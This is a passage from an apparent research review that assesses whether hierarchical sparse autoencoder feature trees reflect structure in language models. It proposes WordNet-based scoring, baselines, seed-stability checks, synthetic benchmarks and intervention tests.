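### What a direct test would involve

A direct test would give a feature tree no information about the taxonomy until scoring. It could work as follows:

1. Divide WordNet's nouns by subject. Use some subjects, such as food, to settle all thresholds, and hold out others, such as animals and vehicles, for the final score.
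2. For each held-out category, collect passages that mention its members and passages that don't.
3. Match each category to the feature that best separates the two sets, and leave it unmatched if no feature does so well enough.
4. Check the tree's links between matched features against WordNet.

The passages need care because many nouns have several meanings. Nava and Wyart keep only words that have a single meaning within their selection. They also turn WordNet into a tree by giving each noun the parent that gives it the longest chain of ancestors. Scoring would be fairer if it accepted any of a noun's parents, so that a tree isn't marked wrong for placing dogs under domestic animals.

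Precision is the share of the tree's links that are correct, and recall is the share of the taxonomy's links that the tree contains. Suppose the held-out subjects have 400 categories, 200 of which match a feature. Of those 200, 180 have a broader category that also matches a feature, so 180 links are possible. The tree has 150 links between matched features. Of these, 72 go to the nearest broader category that has a feature, and 18 go to a more distant one, such as a link from corgi directly to animal.

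| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, nearest broader category only | 72 / 150 | 0.48 |
| Precision, any broader category | 90 / 150 | 0.60 |
| Recall among matched categories | 72 / 180 | 0.40 |
| Share of all categories placed correctly | 72 / 400 | 0.18 |

The last row is much lower than the others because half of the categories have no matching feature. Reporting only precision would hide this, as would dropping unmatched categories from the score.

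The results need a baseline. The simplest is a shuffled tree, which keeps the features and the number of children per parent but assigns the children at random. Any sensible method should beat it easily, because a random parent for corgis would usually have nothing to do with animals. A harder baseline would replace each parent with another feature on the same topic, such as leashes or veterinary care for corgis. If the real tree barely beat this baseline, its links would reflect shared topics more than category membership.

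Nava and Wyart's results suggest a third comparison, with a tree built by clustering word2vec vectors. Word statistics alone produce much of the hierarchy, so researchers should have to show what a feature tree adds beyond them.

Human raters could judge valid links that WordNet lacks, such as US airports under airports. They would read passages where each feature fires, including some where it fires weakly, without knowing whether the link came from the real tree or a shuffled one. For each pair, they would say which feature is broader, if either, and label the relation as kind-of, part-whole, topic, word form or none. Several people should rate every pair, because how much they agree with each other limits how well any tree can match their ratings.

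## Does the tree belong to the model or to the training method?

A method designed to produce a tree will produce one from almost any activations, so getting a tree is no evidence that the language model has one. H-SAE fixes every link before training starts, Tree SAE assigns every feature to a parent or the root, and the feature-forest SAE gives a parent to 80% of the features below its top level.

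The earlier toy model, with three independent colours and three independent shapes, shows how a false tree can arise. Suppose a small dictionary has one feature for each colour and each shape, and a larger one has nine features for combinations such as "blue square". The blue-square vector has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both blue and square, so tiny random differences determine which becomes its parent. Linking each combination to its parent then produces a set of tidy trees, even though the model has no hierarchy.

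If a tree belongs to the model, retraining the sparse autoencoder from a different random start should give the same tree. The method should also recover a tree planted in artificial data, and changing a parent feature should affect the model differently from changing its child.

### Are features fixed units?

Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its features breaks down into smaller ones). They use two methods to argue that autoencoders do not find such a set.

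The first, stitching, moves features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Leask and colleagues applied it mainly to eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, all trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. For each feature in the larger dictionary, they found the most similar decoder vector in the smaller one. Adding a feature with a similarity below 0.7 usually reduced the reconstruction error, so they called these features novel. Adding one with a similarity above 0.7 usually increased the error, because the combined dictionary then represented the same information twice. These features can instead replace their counterparts in the smaller dictionary. By adding novel features and swapping the others, they moved step by step from 768 features to 12,288. The swaps nearly always lowered L0, though the paper is inconsistent about whether they also reduced the error.

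Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the smallest, and adding them all to the smallest reduced its error by almost 10%. One fires on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this feature fires, the smaller dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger dictionary's is 0.29 higher. The smaller dictionary is therefore incomplete, and a larger one adds new features as well as dividing existing ones into finer ones.

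Some of the 657 features may still have a parent in the smaller dictionary. In the earlier corgi example without absorption, the corgi vector is at right angles to the dogs vector, so stitching would count the corgi feature as novel even if the smaller dictionary had a good dogs feature. With full absorption, the similarity is 0.71, and the corgi feature would narrowly count as a replacement.

The second method tests whether features are atomic by training a meta-autoencoder, which is a sparse autoencoder that breaks the decoder vectors of another one down into components. Leask and colleagues trained one with 2,304 components on a GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 features, with about four components active per feature. It explained 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. A rugby feature broke down into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R, and a feature for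 the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

In a test of the components, GPT-4o-mini read descriptions of those active on one feature and chose which of five features they belonged to. It chose correctly in 73% of 1,000 cases, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong options were random features, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough to find the right one.

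The components closely resemble the features of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced the components' vectors with their nearest neighbours from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, the meta-autoencoder performed only slightly worse. So a feature in a large dictionary can be a combination of several features from a small one, but a tree keeps only one of them as the parent. For example, linking rugby to sports activities would show that it is a kind of sport, while linking it to Ireland would reflect a shared topic and linking it to the letter R would reflect its spelling.

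The figure of four components depends partly on the meta-autoencoder's sparsity limit, and the meta-autoencoder leaves 45% of the variance unexplained. Leask and colleagues tested only two language models and are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. In a method that uses one dictionary per level, that choice also determines which concepts can appear at each level.

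### Do the same features come back?

Researchers can test whether an autoencoder learns the same features each time by retraining it with a different random seed, which changes only its starting weights. For GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size, Leask and colleagues found that 94% of features had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found far fewer shared features. Two seeds shared 42% of features in dictionaries of about 33,000 features for Pythia 160M, and 30% in dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. Their matching rule was stricter. A feature counted as shared only if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched it to the same feature in the other dictionary, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. They attribute the higher figures for GPT-2 to smaller dictionaries and to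 the older sparsity penalty, which gave more overlap than the top-k rule in their tests. Overlap also fell when they let more features be active at once, and rose with longer training.

Even after nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in no other run. Some of these features were clear, such as one that fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, whose explanation scored 0.865. The feature matched to it in another run had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words.

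Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 top-k autoencoders with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2 and compared only their decoder vectors. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but many features reappeared in nearly all of them and a smaller group in almost none.

The unstable features matter less for a tree of meanings. They fire less often, and removing them has little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions. They also respond more to spelling. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% of the explanations for unstable features and 32% of those for stable ones. Features for broader meanings are therefore more likely to reappear after retraining.

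A feature's firing rate is still a poor guide to its stability. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), firing frequency alone had an AUROC of 0.61 for predicting which features would recur, compared with 0.87 for six statistics together. A parent that fires often can therefore be specific to one run. The share of stable features also depended on the sparsity setting, falling from 64% with 64 features active at a time to 56% with 128 and almost zero with 256.

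Very small dictionaries can be stable. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), a dictionary of 15 features for whole sentences had an average match of 93% across five seeds. The top level of a tree might also be stable if it is small enough, but in the feature-forest SAE that level has 2,048 features.

Two features with similar vectors may still play different roles in the model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether removing either of two matched features has the same effect on the output of the vision model DINOv2. The share of pairs that pass rises from layer 6 to layer 11, so a match is better evidence of a shared role at layer 11 than at layer 6.

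### Do the same links come back?

A link can recur only if both of its features recur. The table shows the share of links and four-level chains that could recur if each feature recurred independently at the rates above.

| Features that recur | Both ends of a link | All four features in a chain |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 88% | 78% |
| 75% | 56% | 32% |
| 42% | 18% | 3% |
| 30% | 9% | 1% |

Stable features may tend to link to other stable features, which would raise these figures. But for a link to reappear, its two features must both reappear and be linked again. In the example of colours and shapes, every feature could reappear, but with the blue square placed under square instead of blue.

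Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features occupy much the same region of the activation space in every run, even though they don't recur individually. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their decoder vectors in one run did almost as well in another. The researchers conclude that different runs often divide the same region in different ways. A parent feature for time might therefore recur while its children changed, with one run separating short periods from long ones and the next separating nouns from adverbs. Both trees would look sensible, but we would have no reason to treat one division, rather than the other, as the model's own.

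No published study appears to test whether individual links recur across seeds, layers or models. Luo and colleagues trained the feature-forest SAE on three layers of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of Qwen3-4B, but they compared averages such as activation coverage, which can be the same even when two forests share no links. They also report no repeat runs with different seeds.

Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. Features in neighbouring layers may therefore match partly because their autoencoders began with the same values.

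To test whether links recur, one could match the features of two independently trained forests one to one and then compare the parents of matched features. Suppose one forest has 1,000 links. For 560 of them, both features have a match in the other forest, and in 420 of those cases the matches are also linked. The recurrence rate is then 75% among links that could recur and 42% overall. Comparing these results with those from post-hoc forests would show how much the built-in links add. The test would also need forests trained on a language model with random weights, since such models yield interpretable features too. If links recurred as often there, the cause could be the input text rather than what the model learned.

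### Can autoencoders recover a planted tree?

Researchers know the true feature trees in artificial data. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) builds 128 trees into artificial activations with 768 dimensions. Each tree has three levels below its root, with four children per parent, which gives 10,880 features across all the trees. Another 5,504 features belong to no tree. A child can be active only when its parent is, siblings are never active together, and a child's strength rises with its parent's. About 34 features are active at once.

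They trained five kinds of autoencoder, each with 4,096 features, and matched every learned feature to the true feature it most resembled. They then measured how well the learned feature's firing predicted whether the true feature was present.

- **Nested dictionaries** matched the true features best, with an F1 score of up to about 0.88, but reconstructed the activations poorly.
- **BatchTopK and JumpReLU** came in between and were nearly equal. JumpReLU gives each feature a learned firing threshold and is the type that the feature-forest SAE uses at every level.
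- **Matching pursuit** reconstructed best but matched the true features poorly.
- **Standard autoencoders with a sparsity penalty** did poorly on every measure in a version with deeper trees, where each parent had two children and the branching continued for six steps. The ranking of the other designs stayed the same there.

Linear classifiers trained with the correct answers reached 0.97, so the activations contained the information that the autoencoders missed.

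The result for matching pursuit also makes its earlier success on a small artificial tree less convincing. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the feature directions overlap more, matching pursuit reconstructed its inputs better but matched the true features less well. They conclude that it exploits accidental overlaps between directions.

The benchmark doesn't show how well any method recovers a tree, because it scores features and not the links between them. It also leaves out H-SAE, Tree SAE and the feature-forest SAE. A dictionary with 4,096 features can cover at most 38% of the features in the trees, so it would have to be larger to recover every link. Scoring the links would be easy, since the true parents are known. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reuses the same data and adds autoencoders with random or shuffled weights and one that returns the correct answers.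 These would also be good reference points for a link score.

### How far does artificial data resemble a language model?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their benchmark as a best case for sparse autoencoders. Every artificial concept in it is a single direction, as sparse autoencoders assume, so a design that fails on the benchmark is unlikely to work on a language model. Success would be weaker evidence that a design works on a language model, because real activations may contain structures that the benchmark leaves out.

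Some parts of the data are realistic. The activation vectors are about as long as those in layer 10 of Pythia 160M, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the directions overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. Nested dictionaries and matching pursuit show the same strengths and weaknesses on this data as on real models. But nobody knows how many features a language model has or how many of them form hierarchies.

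The planted trees are also neater than human categories. Each child has only one parent, whereas Einstein belongs under several broader concepts. Siblings are mutually exclusive, and a parent is always at least as common as its child. That last rule helps nested dictionaries, whose first features tend to be the most frequently useful ones. A method could recover all 128 trees and still impose a tree on a language model whose concepts form a network.

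*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) planted a simpler hierarchy and got a much worse result. The data have 64 dimensions and 256 features, which are grouped into 128 pairs. In a chosen share of the pairs, the second feature can be active only when the first is. Plascencia varied this share, the sparsity penalty and the dictionary size, and trained 20 autoencoders for each of ten combinations.

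None of the 200 autoencoders fully recovered the features, which would have required a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 for each one. None merged a pair into a single feature either, although theory predicts that the best possible solution does this in a case with only two features. In the best setting, an average of 3.6% of the true features had a match. The autoencoders still reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, by using roughly 12 to 28 times as many active features as the data required. Doubling the training time in one setting changed almost nothing. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training procedure, covering all 165 planned combinations, also produced no full recovery and no merging.

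An SAE can therefore reconstruct well while finding almost no true features. This weakens the argument that because the links in the feature-forest SAE barely affect reconstruction, they must suit the model. The 20 runs in each setting also ended with nearly the same loss, so similar losses across runs are not evidence that the runs found the right features.

The study's conditions were unusually hard. With no dependent pairs, about eight features were active in 64 dimensions, or one for every 8, compared with one for every 23 in the larger benchmark. Plascencia tested only the standard design with a sparsity penalty, so the result may not apply to the designs used for trees. Making more pairs hierarchical had little effect, but it also made the child features 32 times rarer, so the effects of hierarchy and rarity can't be separated.

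### Does the best tree shape reveal how concepts branch?

Luo and colleagues argue from the shape of their trees that the hierarchy is in the model. Their claim that concepts naturally branch in more than two ways rests on a small difference in Hamming distance, 22.8 with at most two children per parent and 21.3 without that limit.

A simpler explanation is the sizes of the dictionaries, which fix the average at 1.6 children per possible parent, whatever the concepts are like. If children were assigned to parents at random, about 22% of parents would get three or more. A limit of two would then force about a fifth of the links to move to another parent. The limit would probably worsen the score even if the concepts had no natural way of branching.

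A category can also have many members despite the limit of two. Three rounds of two-way splits give eight groups, and the largest dictionary is eight times the size of the smallest. The limit mostly controls how quickly a category can divide.

Luo and colleagues also give no error bars for this comparison. The difference of 1.5 is small compared with the variation in their own method's score, which changes by 3.8 between layers 6 and 20, although variation between layers is not the same as variation between seeds.

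Better evidence would come from varying the seed and the ratio between dictionary sizes, then checking whether certain parents, such as one for animals, consistently have many more children than random assignment would give them. A change in the average would not be informative, because making each level four times as large as the one above would raise it from 1.6 to 3.2 children per possible parent by arithmetic alone.

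### Why do siblings lie close together?

A second argument for the hierarchy uses UMAP, a method that draws high-dimensional points on a flat map while trying to keep neighbours together. Luo and colleagues plotted the activations that trigger two sibling features and those that trigger an unrelated one. The siblings' activations lay closer together, and four further plots showed the same pattern. They take this as a sign that the hierarchy exists in the model's activations and is not only imposed by the training method.

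But the method chooses parents by the similarity of encoder vectors, and a feature fires on activations that align with its encoder vector. If two children have vectors similar to the same parent's, their vectors will usually be similar to each other. For example, if each has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the parent and they have nothing else in common, their similarity to each other is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The activations they fire on would then be likely to lie close together even if the parent-child links had no meaning.

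Krampis, Williams-King and Chanin build this effect into an artificial model in *Geometric Feature Invariance in SAEs*. Each child's direction is a mixture of its parent's direction and a new one at right angles to it. Siblings are similar because they share the parent's direction, and their similarities form visible blocks when plotted. The shared direction is part of the hierarchy planted in their model, but the feature-forest SAE can produce the same pattern by selecting parents in a way that groups any features that happen to be similar.

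In the additional plots, the comparison feature comes from a distant branch of the same forest, so it was likely to be far from the siblings anyway. A fairer comparison would use two features that have different parents but encoder vectors as similar as the siblings'. If the siblings' activations were still closer together, the link to a shared parent would provide information that encoder similarity doesn't. The distances should come from the original activations, because UMAP doesn't reliably preserve distances between separate groups.

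### What happens when researchers change a parent or a child?

Researchers can test whether the model uses two features as a broader and a narrower concept by intervening on them. They remove or increase a feature's contribution to an activation and observe how the model's output changes. None of the published tests of the three architectures appear to use this method on the links between broader and narrower features. Luo and colleagues suggest steering a model at different levels of their forest, but leave it to future work.

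The closest existing evidence is the first-letter experiment described earlier. The narrow feature for "short" carried information that belonged to the broad feature for S, and the model used that information. This is causal evidence for a hierarchical relation, but it concerns spelling and comes from an ordinary autoencoder without a tree.

For a kind-of link, the effects should be asymmetric. Removing the dogs feature's contribution while the model processes a text about a corgi or a greyhound should make it worse at predicting things that are true of dogs in general, such as barking. Removing the corgi feature's contribution should mainly affect predictions of details specific to corgis, such as short legs, and have no effect on predictions in the greyhound text.

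The architectures complicate this test. In H-SAE and Tree SAE, switching off a parent also switches off its children, so the parent would appear to control them even if the link were meaningless. Researchers would have to subtract the parent's contribution while leaving the children's in place. In the feature-forest SAE, a child's contribution may already include its parent's direction, so removing the corgi feature could also remove the model's general information about dogs. Researchers would first have to separate out the part of the child's vector shared with the parent.

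Each test would also need a false parent for comparison, one that fires on the child's tokens as often and as strongly as the real parent. Removing any large contribution can disrupt a model's predictions, so a general drop in performance would be weak evidence for the link. The link would have causal support if the real parent, but not the false one, affected the model's predictions about dogs in general.
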